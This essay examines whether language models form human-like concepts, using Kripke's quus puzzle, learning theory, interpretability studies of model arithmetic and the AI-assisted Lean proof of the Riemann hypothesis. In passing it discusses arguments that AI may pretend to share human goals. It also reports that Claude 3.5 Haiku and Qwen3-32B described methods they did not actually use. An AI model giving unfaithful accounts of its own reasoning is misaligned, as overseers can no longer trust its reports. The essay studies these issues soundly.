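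Barman and colleagues suggest testing whether a model can form a general rule and apply it, as well as whether its answers are right. In one test, the model reads that Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and that she eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. It must write a formula for her daily income, (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d*, then use it on a similar problem about a laboratory that sells ceramic blanks. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025, wrote a correct formula for 191 of 214 problems. It applied 181 of these correctly to the new problem, but only 90 when the test used much larger numbers. So a model can state the right rule and still fail to follow it. These tests are also finite, so a perfect score would not satisfy Kripke's sceptic, but they can detect a model that gets the right answers in the wrong way.

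### What learning theory can guarantee

Learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, approaches the same problem by asking how often a rule could be wrong on new cases. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give the example of a spam filter that learns from one group of people's email and then has to work for somebody else. They proved an upper limit on the error rate, which in its simplest form is:

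error on new cases ≤ error on old cases + *d* + *λ*

This holds for every rule in a class *H*, the rules that the learner is able to adopt.

The error on old cases is how often the rule is wrong on the training distribution, which developers can estimate with ordinary tests.

The term *d* measures how far the old and new distributions differ, counting only differences that matter to rules in *H*. Any two rules in *H* disagree on some share of the old cases and some share of the new ones, and *d* is the largest gap between those two shares across all pairs of rules. Estimating *d* requires samples of old and new cases, but not the right answers for them.

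The term *λ* is the smallest sum of error rates on the old and new cases that any single rule can achieve. Suppose the new user considers the newsletters that everyone else wanted to be spam. Then no single rule will suit everybody, *λ* will be large, and we cannot expect training on the old email alone to produce a good filter.

Kripke's example shows how the limit can become useless. The theorem covers yes-or-no questions, so let each case be a sum with a proposed answer, either the true total or 5, to be judged right or wrong. The old cases use only numbers below 57, and every new case includes a larger one. Addition and quus agree on all the old cases and disagree on all the new ones, so if *H* contains both, *d* is 1. For a model with a perfect record on the old cases, the limit on the error rate for new cases is 0 + 1 + 0, or 100%. No proof could lower this limit without further assumptions,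 because it must hold for every rule in *H*, including quus, which has a perfect record on the old cases but is wrong about every new one.

The result improves if *H* is smaller. Suppose *H* contains only addition and Smith's addition without carrying, which disagree on many of the old cases too. If they disagree on 60% of the old cases and 80% of the new ones, *d* is 0.2, and a rule that is right on every old case can be wrong on at most 20% of the new ones. We can now infer something about the new cases from the old ones, but only because we excluded quus in advance.

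In practice, a developer has to estimate *d* from samples, which adds another term to the limit. This term grows with the flexibility of *H*, which learning theorists measure by the largest number of cases that the rules in *H* can sort in every possible way. If that number is only 10, and the developer has 1,000 samples each of old and new cases and wants 95% confidence, the extra term is about 1.6. The limit is then uninformative, because no error rate can exceed 1. With 100,000 samples of each, the term falls to about 0.2. For a network with billions of weights, the measure of flexibility is likely to run into the billions too, so the formula would require an enormous number of samples.

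The other obstacle is estimating *λ*, which usually requires at least some new cases with known right answers, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020). Developers who can't check a model's judgments on unfamiliar cases don't have such answers. They can assume that *λ* is small, but the theorem doesn't justify that assumption.

### Which of the fitting rules will a model learn?

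A *counting argument* concludes that a model will almost certainly learn a wrong rule, because far more wrong rules than right ones fit any set of examples. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) shows that the same reasoning also leads to false conclusions. Belrose and Pope mainly criticize a similar argument that future AI systems will probably pretend to share our goals, but they test the reasoning on addition.

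One network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of such numbers and 19,999 possible totals, so the number of ways to assign a total to every pair while getting all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all of those assignments are wrong about most other pairs, but the network did well on sums it had not seen. Networks can also learn bad rules. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training examples and no better than chance on others. Ordinary training avoids such networks.

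The result of a count also depends on what we count. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, a nineteenth-century puzzle. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and someone draws a straight line across the circle at random. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is one third if they choose the line's two endpoints at random, one half if they choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and one quarter if they choose the line's midpoint at random within the circle. We can't say which answer is right without knowing how they draw the line.

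For a neural network, it makes more sense to count weight settings than to count rules. Some readers who replied to Belrose and Pope argued that simple rules correspond to more settings, so counting settings would correctly predict that networks often generalise well. This is a reasonable fix, but the prediction depends much more on the claim about simplicity than on the counting.

Quus is a poor guess about what a model has learned. Belrose and Pope mention that networks tend to prefer rules where a small change in the input produces a small change in the output. Quus breaks this pattern, since 56 quus 56 is 112 but 57 quus 56 is 5.

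However, a bias towards simple rules doesn't protect against every partial match. The unseen sums in Belrose and Pope's example were still four-digit sums, and a partial match gets familiar kinds of case right by definition. Some wrong rules are also simpler than the right one. Checking whether a number is divisible by any of 11 fixed primes takes less work than checking whether it has any divisor other than 1 and itself, and the extra work wouldn't make a network more accurate on the small numbers it was trained on. Belrose and Pope also cite a finding by John Miller and colleagues that accuracy in training predicts accuracy on somewhat different tests very well, but the accuracy on those tests can still be lower.

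One of the replies to the essay describes a 2023 experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained a program to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end. The program learned to go right, whether or not the coin was there. "Go right" is a simple rule that fits the training, unlike the countless bizarre rules that also fit. The researchers could fix the problem by moving the coin in only a couple of percent of the training games, because they knew which two rules they needed to separate.

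Developers can also try to train a better bias into a network. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tried this by giving a network many small invented languages, in which some words stood for coloured discs and others for operations on them, such as repeating a disc three times. They hoped it would learn to combine words by rule, as people do. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) re-examined the network in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* and found that it struggled with rules even slightly outside its training, and was unreliable on many problems within it. The network is not a large language model, so the result provides little evidence about how well today's models do. It does illustrate a general difficulty with this approach, since a bias learned from examples is itself a rule that fits a finite record.

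### Could a model's concepts be completely different from ours?

Davidson (1973), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that nobody can make sense of two speakers having no concepts in common. His argument applies to a model that agrees with us in conversation but shares none of our concepts, which might seem possible if a finite record leaves so much open. Davidson took two speakers to share a conceptual scheme, meaning a whole system of concepts, if each could translate the other's language.

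Suppose someone claims to have found a language that we cannot translate at all. To show that it is a language, they would have to show that its speakers use it to express beliefs. But we can't work out people's complicated beliefs without understanding what they say. We can only begin by assuming that most of what they say is true, and matching their sentences with the circumstances in which they accept them. If this works, we can translate the language after all, and if it fails completely, we have no evidence that there was a language there. Calling the speakers' scheme "largely true but not translatable" doesn't help because, according to Davidson, we have no grasp of truth in a language apart from translation into one that we understand.

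None of this rules out a partial match. Davidson accepted that one language may have words with no equivalent in another, and said that we can recognise such gaps because translation works well around them. In his example, a ketch sails by and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ in the position of the smaller one. If your companion could see the boat clearly, the most likely explanation is that they use "yawl" differently from you. You can conclude this only because you agree about so much else, including that there is a boat.

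A partial match already includes that kind of agreement. We can say that a model is wrong about 1,369 because it agrees with us about 1,361, division, and what the question means.

Davidson also denied that partial failures of translation support the idea of different conceptual schemes. He argued that when others disagree with us, no general principle requires us to say that they have different concepts rather than different beliefs. If he is right, it may be partly a matter of choice whether we say the model has a strange concept of "prime" or a false belief about 1,369.

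His method of interpretation also has a drawback when people apply it to models. Interpreters who start by assuming that a speaker is mostly right will translate the speaker's "plus" as addition, and every sum of numbers below 57 will confirm the translation.

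## How do language models add, and where does their addition fail?

Researchers can't tell which rule a model follows from its correct sums alone, but they can also look at what happens inside the model while it adds. Arithmetic suits this work because nobody disputes the right answers. Most of the models studied are small and old by current standards, and they usually had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps.

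In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three models, each with between six and eight billion weights, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. These models receive 68 as a single token, so the input doesn't show that it consists of a 6 and an 8. The models have to learn such facts from how numbers occur in text.

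### A line and four circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the models represent a number partly by its position on a line, with larger numbers further along, and partly by its positions on several circles. Each circle works like a clock face. On the circle with a period of 10, the numbers 0 to 9 go round once and 10 lands in the same place as 0. The number 68 therefore shares a place with 8, 18 and 28, and its position gives its last digit. A circle with a period of 2 separates odd numbers from even ones, and two more circles have periods of 5 and 100. A line and a circle together make a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call the whole pattern a generalized helix:

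*h*(*a*) = *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/2), sin(2π*a*/2), cos(2π*a*/5), sin(2π*a*/5), cos(2π*a*/10), sin(2π*a*/10), cos(2π*a*/100), sin(2π*a*/100)]

Here *h*(*a*) is the model's internal activity for the number *a*. In GPT-J, this activity consists of 4,096 values. The brackets hold nine values: *a* itself, which gives the position on the line, and a cosine and a sine for each circle, which give the position on that circle. *C* is a grid of fixed coefficients that turns the nine values into the 4,096. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose *C* to fit the activity they recorded.

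On a clock with ten hours, moving 8 hours and then 7 hours takes you to 5. Adding two numbers therefore means adding their angles, which is why researchers call this method the "clock" algorithm. For 68 plus 57, the four circles give these results:

| Period | Angle of 68 | Angle of 57 | Total | Total without full turns | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 180° | 1 |
| 5 | 216° | 144° | 360° | 0° | 0 |
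| 10 | 288° | 252° | 540° | 180° | 5 |
| 100 | 244.8° | 205.2° | 450° | 90° | 25 |

Every whole number with these remainders ends in 25, so the answer could be 25, 125, 225 and so on. Even an imprecise position on the line is enough to pick out 125, because the sum of 68 and 57 is much larger than 25 and smaller than 225. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that many of the units that produce the answer follow a pattern with a period of 200, which puts 25 and 125 on opposite sides of a circle. They suggest that GPT-J may use this pattern to separate totals below 100 from larger ones, but they did not show that it uses the line to choose between the possible answers.

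The circle with a period of 100 gives the last two digits, but neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart, so a small error would turn 25 into 26. Circles with shorter periods help because neighbouring numbers on them are farther apart, at 36° when the period is 10. The line by itself is even less reliable than the circle with a period of 100. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of numbers and added by measuring along it. The line fitted almost perfectly, but this method correctly answered fewer than 20% of sums with totals below 100, while GPT-J correctly answered more than 80%.

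### Does the model use the helix?

A good fit shows that the helix is present, but not that the models use it. To test whether they do, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave the models a sum, such as 20 plus 57, and replaced the activity for the first number with the activity the helix formula predicts for another number, such as 68. If a model uses the helix, it should then give a higher score to 125, which is 68 plus 57.

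In GPT-J, inserting the real activity for the other number raised the right answer's score by 8.34 on average, and inserting the nine-value helix raised it by 7.21. A general-purpose summary of the activity, which also had nine values but no built-in circles, raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Removing the helix from the activity did about as much damage as removing all of the activity.

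They then traced the steps through GPT-J's 28 layers. Components called attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for both numbers to the last position in the text, where the model predicts the answer. Units in layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for the total, and later layers turn that helix into an answer.

The rotation itself is missing from this account. A standard formula would do it:

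cos(*α* + *β*) = cos *α* cos *β* − sin *α* sin *β*

With 288° and 252°, this gives 0.309 × (−0.309) − (−0.951) × (−0.951), which is −1, the cosine of 180° (the angle for 5). Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that GPT-J does something like this, but they couldn't isolate the calculation. There is good evidence that GPT-J has a helix for the total and uses it, but only indirect evidence of how it computes that helix. In Llama, the most accurate of the three models, the helix for the total had less influence, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama uses other methods as well. GPT-J also represents information about numbers that the helix doesn't capture. When the task was to multiply by 1.5, for example, the general-purpose summary did better.

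GPT-J's mistakes also suggest how it adds. When it gave a wrong number, the number was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. This is probably because its scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so 115 and 135 score highly along with 125 as answers to 68 plus 57. Kripke's Smith, who never carries, would also answer 115, but forgetting to carry is a less likely cause of GPT-J's errors, because they were no more common in sums that need a carry.

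### One method or many rules of thumb?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had reached a different conclusion by studying GPT-J, Pythia and two versions of Llama 3. They examined individual units while the models did problems such as 226 − 68. One unit in Llama 3 8B is active whenever the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other units respond to the last digit, or to whether one of the numbers is even. No unit produces the answer alone, but many of them slightly raise the score of 158, and together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", or collection of rules of thumb.

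About 200 units in each middle and later layer were enough for most of the model's performance on each operation. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these units to a simple rule. Accuracy started at 95%, and switching off all the units for one rule reduced it by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. Switching off units from several rules that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more. In Pythia, switching off 25 units per layer in this way was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

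The two accounts are partly compatible. A unit that responds when the total ends in 5 could be using the circle with a period of 10, and a unit that responds to a range could be using the line. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found that the important units in GPT-J respond in regular cycles to the two numbers and their total. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use circular features, but think these are only part of the mechanism. The accounts still differ on whether the units work together on one representation of the total or mostly contribute separately.

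This matters for unfamiliar sums because a clock handles every pair of numbers on its face in the same way, while a collection of separate rules could fail to cover some pairs. Nikankin and colleagues looked for such gaps in 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers. Slightly more rules applied to the problems the model got wrong, but together those rules gave the right answer a little less support. As with GPT-J's errors of 10, a weak signal seems a likelier cause of these failures than a missing rule.

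Both studies used numbers short enough to be single tokens, and neither explains how a model would add longer ones. The helix may not keep its original form even up to 100, where GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that GPT-J represents three-digit numbers differently from shorter ones.

A model can use a strange method and still get the correct answer. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, looked at how Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August. Llama converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, though it would be natural to go around a circle of twelve months.

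### Claude's description of its own addition

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that asking a model how it adds is an unreliable way to find out. The company's researchers traced how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the total at roughly 92, and another worked out the last digit exactly. The network had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the estimate and the last digit point to 95.

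When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that this happens because Claude learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do sums internally without such guidance. Nothing in that training ensures that the explanation matches the method Claude uses, so the explanation would probably sound just as good if that method were faulty.

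The mistaken description is harmless here because both methods are sound and give 95. Claude also uses the same parts outside plain sums. Researchers found the part that adds 6 and 9 active in a list of academic references, where Claude had to predict the year a journal's 36th volume came out. When they replaced it with the part that adds 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. However, their method captures only a fraction of what Claude computes, so its addition may involve steps they did not see.

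### What happens with longer numbers

A person can get a sum wrong by making a slip in applying the right rule or by following a different rule. Slips become more common as sums get longer, and less common when the person can use pen and paper. Someone following a different rule will make the same kind of mistake wherever that rule differs from addition, even with pen and paper.

Barman and colleagues gave six models further training on sums of numbers up to a certain length, then tested them on sums up to four digits longer. The results for four of the models, including one with an aid that marks which column each digit belongs to, were:

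| Model | Longest numbers in training | Accuracy up to that length | 1 or 2 digits longer | 3 or 4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B with column aid | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie 7B | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |

Occasional slips can't explain such a sudden collapse. If Llama made slips at a steady rate per digit, its 94% accuracy on numbers of up to 15 digits would still leave it with more than 80% of 17-digit sums right. The collapse also doesn't show that Llama learned a different operation. As Barman and colleagues point out, longer numbers test whether a model can represent the numbers as well as whether it can add them. The column aid helped Qwen3 a great deal even though it contains no information about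 carrying, so part of the problem was lining up the digits.

They also used probes to look for the remainders that the clock account relies on. At the point where Llama 3.2 1B was about to answer, a probe could read the last digit of the first number with 87.0% accuracy and that of the second with 98.1%. For the last digit of the total, accuracy was 12.7%, hardly better than the 10% that guessing would give. So this model, after its training on sums, doesn't seem to build the kind of helix for the total that GPT-J does. (The probe could detect only simple patterns, so the model might encode the digit in a more complicated way.)

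Extra training meant to improve how the model represents numbers raised the figure for the total to 84.8%. Accuracy rose to 26.7% on sums one or two digits longer than before, but was still only 0.1% on sums three or four digits longer. Having the right remainders for short sums is evidently not enough for the model to add long ones.

Another experiment put the rule for addition in the prompt. The models had to add one column at a time, writing down the remaining digits, the carry and the answer so far at each step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. This decline is much closer to what slips would produce, since a constant error rate per column that gives 90% at five digits would give about 48% at 35. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 82% to 0%, where the same calculation predicts 25%.

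Qwen3-32B's written steps show that it wasn't simply following the rule with occasional mistakes. Its carries were right only 49.4% of the time, about as often as if it had always written the same digit. When it added 55,900 and 40,560, it put a 0 in the answer at every step, then gave the correct total of 96,460. Across the whole experiment, its written steps led to the correct total in only 28 of the 594 sums it got right. Like Claude, it apparently got its answers in some way other than the one it wrote down.

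### A hundreds digit that means "carry"

A much smaller model gives a clearer example of a wrong rule. *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (Shintani, 2026) trained it on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written with leading zeros, as in 49+07=056. Adding digit by digit requires only 200 facts: what to write and carry for each pair of digits, with and without a carry from the previous column. The training data contained all 200, so a missing fact cannot explain the model's failures on longer numbers.

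The network got 92% of the two-digit sums right. When Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra zero in front of each number, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08%. This is a failure to read a new layout, so it is weak evidence about the network's concept of addition. Training on both layouts raised accuracy on the new layout to 44%, but the network still got every genuine three-digit sum without a carry into the hundreds wrong.

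The network had learned a reasonable but wrong rule for the hundreds digit. Two numbers below 100 total at most 198, so the hundreds digit is 1 when there is a carry from the tens and 0 otherwise. The network could therefore treat this digit as a signal that a carry had occurred. That rule is right for every sum in its training, but for 289 plus 173 it gives a hundreds digit of 1, when the total is 462. This is a partial match in the strict sense, and we can both identify the network's rule and explain why the network learned it.

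To test this explanation, Shintani compared the network's scores for the true hundreds digit and the digit that a carry signal would give. The carry-signal digit scored much higher. Extra training on examples aimed at this mistake reversed the result, while the same amount of extra training on familiar sums did not. This evidence comes from the network's behaviour and scores, not from a full account of its internal calculation.

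Correcting the mistake exposed others. On three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds, the network now got the top two digits right 69% of the time, but the whole answer only 3%. Further examples showing which lower digits go with which upper ones raised accuracy to between 54% and 70% on the three kinds of three-digit sum. In a slightly larger network, most of the remaining errors were in the tens digit, which tended to be too low without a carry into the hundreds and too high with one. A single accuracy score would have hidden these differences, and someone who saw only the first failure might have concluded that the network could not add at all.

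### Learning arithmetic without zero

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested how models handle a new number, whereas longer sums put familiar digits in new places. They trained models on addition and subtraction problems with two to four single-digit numbers, such as 2−1+4+5=10, but left out every problem that contained zero or had zero as its answer. The models still learned to write the symbol 0 because it appeared at the end of answers such as 10 and 20. The tests included problems such as 3−3 and 2+6+0.

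None of the models learned to handle zero, including versions that had first learned from a large amount of English text and were the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Two open models with about a billion weights also failed. The researchers gave them new symbols for the digits and signs so they couldn't rely on arithmetic they already knew.

The GPT-2-sized model that had learned from English got more than 60% of the test problems right when 64 of its 10,000 training problems involved zero, and more than 90% when 1,024 did. A model that hadn't learned from English needed about twice as many examples with zero to do as well, which suggests that knowing a language made zero easier to learn.

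The failure seems to be partly due to zero's position at the end of the range, since nine was also hard. When Zeng and colleagues left out each of the other digits in turn, the models did best on those in the middle. In base 8, where the highest digit is seven, zero and seven were the hardest. A network can work out how a digit such as five behaves from its neighbours on both sides.

The lack of zero is also a weak reason to call the models' arithmetic alien. The Babylonians used a symbol to mark an empty place in a number, much as these models used 0 in 10 and 20, long before the Indian mathematician Brahmagupta defined zero as a number in 628. The models had also seen no problem that showed what adding zero does, so their failure on 2+6+0 may come more from an unfamiliar use of a symbol than from a mistaken rule for adding.

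### Long sums in current models

These experiments don't show how accurately current frontier models add. Barman and colleagues switched off Qwen3's ability to reason at length before answering, and most of the other models never had it. Frontier models, which help to prove famous conjectures, can routinely do 35-digit sums. They can reason in writing, adding column by column and checking the result, or run a short program that adds numbers with thousands of digits exactly.

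When a model uses a program to add, the remaining risks are that it fails to recognise that a problem calls for addition or copies the numbers wrongly. The network may still use circles or rules of thumb when it answers directly, but with the program, the system can correctly add numbers that the network alone would get wrong. This requires an exact procedure for addition. Developers have no such procedure for deciding what counts as harm, so they can't compensate for a faulty concept of harm in the same way.

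## What is shared when a model proves a theorem that nobody can follow?

Finding a proof of a hard theorem usually takes an idea, because there is no routine method to follow as there is for adding two long numbers. In 2026, AI models proved several theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. If models have concepts that people lack, research mathematics is a likely place to find them. It is also a field where we can be sure that a model is right without understanding how it reached its result.

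### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Riemann linked the number of primes below any limit to the zeros of the zeta function, the inputs where it equals 0. These inputs are complex numbers, which we can picture as points on a plane. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find. The hypothesis is that all the others lie on the vertical line where the real part is 1/2.

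On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. He released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of a paper. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. According to the Hindustan Times, Alpöge chose the approach and Claude supplied key steps. He admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

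The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day in a Lean community blog post, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that all 175,187 files passed and that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms. Kevin Buzzard, who helped verify the proof, said that mathematicians knew it was correct but did not know what it was.

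### Too long, badly explained, or new?

A proof can be hard to follow because it is too long, its author explained it badly, or it rests on an idea that nobody has had before. Of these, only a new idea might be evidence about a model's concepts, although people often understand a new idea easily once someone shows it to them.

Most of the Riemann proof's length was unnecessary. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* reports an analysis that found the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools for it, including much established theory that was not yet in Mathlib. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. They expanded the definitions into one long, flat argument, looked for steps to simplify, and then repackaged the result. Some parts needed completely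 different arguments.

The proof was also badly explained. Only one of the original files contained any comments. In Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, Alpöge accepts that the code is "full of garbage" and says he was joking when he mentioned 250,000 pages for a prose version.

We need to know how the proof works to judge whether it contains a new idea. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) explains part of it in six pages. The argument adds up weights attached to certain primes. If the zeta function had a zero off the critical line, this total would sometimes rise far above a certain ceiling, so showing that it stays below the ceiling proves the hypothesis. Holtz shows that it is enough to check the total on average at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on). MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026) notes that this part uses only results known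 before Alpöge's announcement.

Holtz does not prove the hard part, that the total stays below the ceiling. That proof is based on a method Sergei Stepanov devised in the 1960s for a simpler problem related to the Riemann hypothesis. Stepanov limited the number of points by building a polynomial that is zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeated zeros each time they occur. If it has a zero repeated ten times at every point, there can be at most ten points.

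Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, which summarises Rubinstein's 15-step explanation, says that the proof builds objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size. In a simple case of this conflict, a nonzero whole number divisible by 1,024 cannot be smaller than 1,024 in size.

The proof builds these objects with theta lifts, which are standard operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes chains of about √*x* lifts for a sum that runs up to *x*, so a sum up to one million uses about 1,000 lifts in a row. Claude suggested the length of the chain, and MeteoWeb calls the chain the decisive creative leap.

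So the proof does seem to contain a new idea, but one that combines known tools, and specialists are still cautious about how new it is. In the Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating says that at first glance it uses "completely different ingredients" from OpenAI's October proof of a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Researchers found many familiar ideas in that earlier proof. James Maynard says it is too early to tell how much of the Riemann proof is conceptual breakthrough and how much existing technique. According to Understanding AI, Terence Tao expected in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The outline so far looks more like a new connection.

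### Turning the proof into prose

A team in Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević produced what seems to be the first account of the whole proof in ordinary mathematical language. Slijepčević told srednja.hr (*Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*) that at least ten summaries appeared within a day of the announcement, but that they covered only the top 15 to 20 percent of the proof. The chain of theta lifts was much deeper in the proof. Several dozen AI agents took four days to extract it, and mathematicians sent them hundreds of prompts to keep them from getting lost.

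The team recognised results by two Croatian mathematicians, Marko Tadić and Goran Muić, in some of the key steps, although the code did not mention them. Slijepčević says experts now understand the key elements well, and a professional mathematician could read and check the whole proof, though it would probably take several years. If so, the main remaining obstacle to following the proof is its length.

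Other accounts are less complete or less thoroughly checked. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page draft with the help of three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements but does not prove them. Root.cz mentions two longer accounts, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, but AI did much of the work on them and nobody has yet reviewed them in full.

### Erdős problem 1196

AI also solved Erdős problem 1196 in 2026, using a strategy that surprised specialists. The problem concerns sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as 6, 10 and 15. Each member *n* contributes 1/(*n* log *n*) to a total. The question is whether that total can be noticeably more than 1 when every member is very large.

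The solution shows that it cannot. It starts from an enormous number and repeatedly divides by a prime or a power of a prime, chosen at random according to fixed probabilities. From 12, for example, it divides by 2 about 28% of the time, by 3 about 44%, and by 4 about 28%. Each number reached divides all the earlier ones, so the process can land on at most one member of the set, and the probabilities of landing on each member add up to at most 1. The probability of landing on *n* is close to 1/(*n* log *n*), so the sum of 1/(*n* log *n*) over the set can't be much more than 1.

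The probabilities come from the von Mangoldt function, which number theorists have used since the nineteenth century. Specialists had not thought to use it this way, but they had all the concepts they needed to understand the solution.

### Why a partial match can't make a checked theorem false

If Claude's concept of a prime were the faulty rule "not divisible by any prime up to 31", Claude might write a proof that relies on 1,369 being prime. Lean would reject that step, because 1,369 is 37 × 37 and doesn't meet the formal definition of a prime.

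A formal definition determines what a term applies to in every case, including cases nobody has met. Lean's checker applies the definitions and the rules of logic mechanically, so its result doesn't depend on Claude's understanding or ours. A model with a faulty concept may waste time on proofs that fail, or miss proofs that would work, but it can't use that concept to get a false theorem accepted.

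This depends on the checker working properly. The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small piece of code, the kernel, does the checking, and that programmers have written versions of it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Several versions accepted the Riemann proof, including two that come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof.

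People and machines do need a shared meaning at one point, where someone confirms that the formal statement says what mathematicians meant. For example, the zeta function is often introduced as this sum:

1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

The sum gives a finite value only when the real part of *s* is greater than 1, and the function has no zeros there. A formal version of the hypothesis that covered only those inputs would be true but trivial. Lean would accept a short proof of it, but the Riemann hypothesis would still be open.

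Mathematicians took precautions against this. People wrote the formal statement before anyone had a proof (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025, *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*). The same project used the statement's definitions to prove known results, including Dirichlet's theorem on primes, which is some evidence that the definitions are right. After Alpöge's announcement, two separate programs confirmed that his theorem was exactly the statement in Mathlib, which experts had already vetted.

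On 29 November, the organisation Axiom Math announced that it had extended Alpöge's method to other zeta functions. According to Root.cz, its code passes the computer checks but takes three theorems from the literature as assumptions. Someone still has to confirm that the formal versions of those theorems match the published ones.

"Harm" and "honesty" have no definitions of this kind. A developer could write a formal definition of harm and have a computer verify that a plan causes none, but the result would be reliable only if the definition were right. People disagree about what counts as harm even in familiar cases, so no group of experts could vet the definition as number theorists vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

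### Is a correct answer enough?

In September 2026, more than two dozen winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, objected to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, accepts that AI can solve major problems, but describes solutions as a proxy for the real goal of understanding. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, quoted Tao, one of the signatories, as saying that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from the Riemann proof.

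De Toffoli and Duede (*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*) argue that people should be able to understand and share a proof. They think proof is special because readers can in principle check it for themselves instead of taking someone's word for it. Someone who believes the Riemann hypothesis because Lean accepted a proof of 17 million lines has an excellent reason to believe it, but does not understand why it is true.

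Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, agrees that proving a theorem no longer requires understanding it, but defends Alpöge for releasing the proof. Calegari thinks the work of understanding can now begin. News.at's *Mathematik und KI* reports that he wants journals to give more weight to ideas and exposition, and authors to explain why their results are interesting.

Some people are optimistic that AI will explain its proofs as well as find them. The weeks after the announcement partly support this view, since AI did much of the work of shortening the Riemann proof and turning it into prose, and ChatGPT helped with Holtz's six pages. Anthropic reported that in August its mathematicians had already restated another of Claude's results about the zeta function concisely. But researchers have complained that AI explains its arguments poorly, and Slijepčević is still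 looking for a shorter proof that mathematicians could understand intuitively.

Explaining a proof is also different from explaining how the model found it. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added numbers by the school method when it had used another, and a readable account of the Riemann proof could be equally misleading about Claude's thinking. Readers can check the account of the proof against the Lean code, but the code does not record how Claude came up with the chain of theta lifts. Claude may have used concepts in its search that never appear in the proof.

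## Do models and people arrive at the same concepts?

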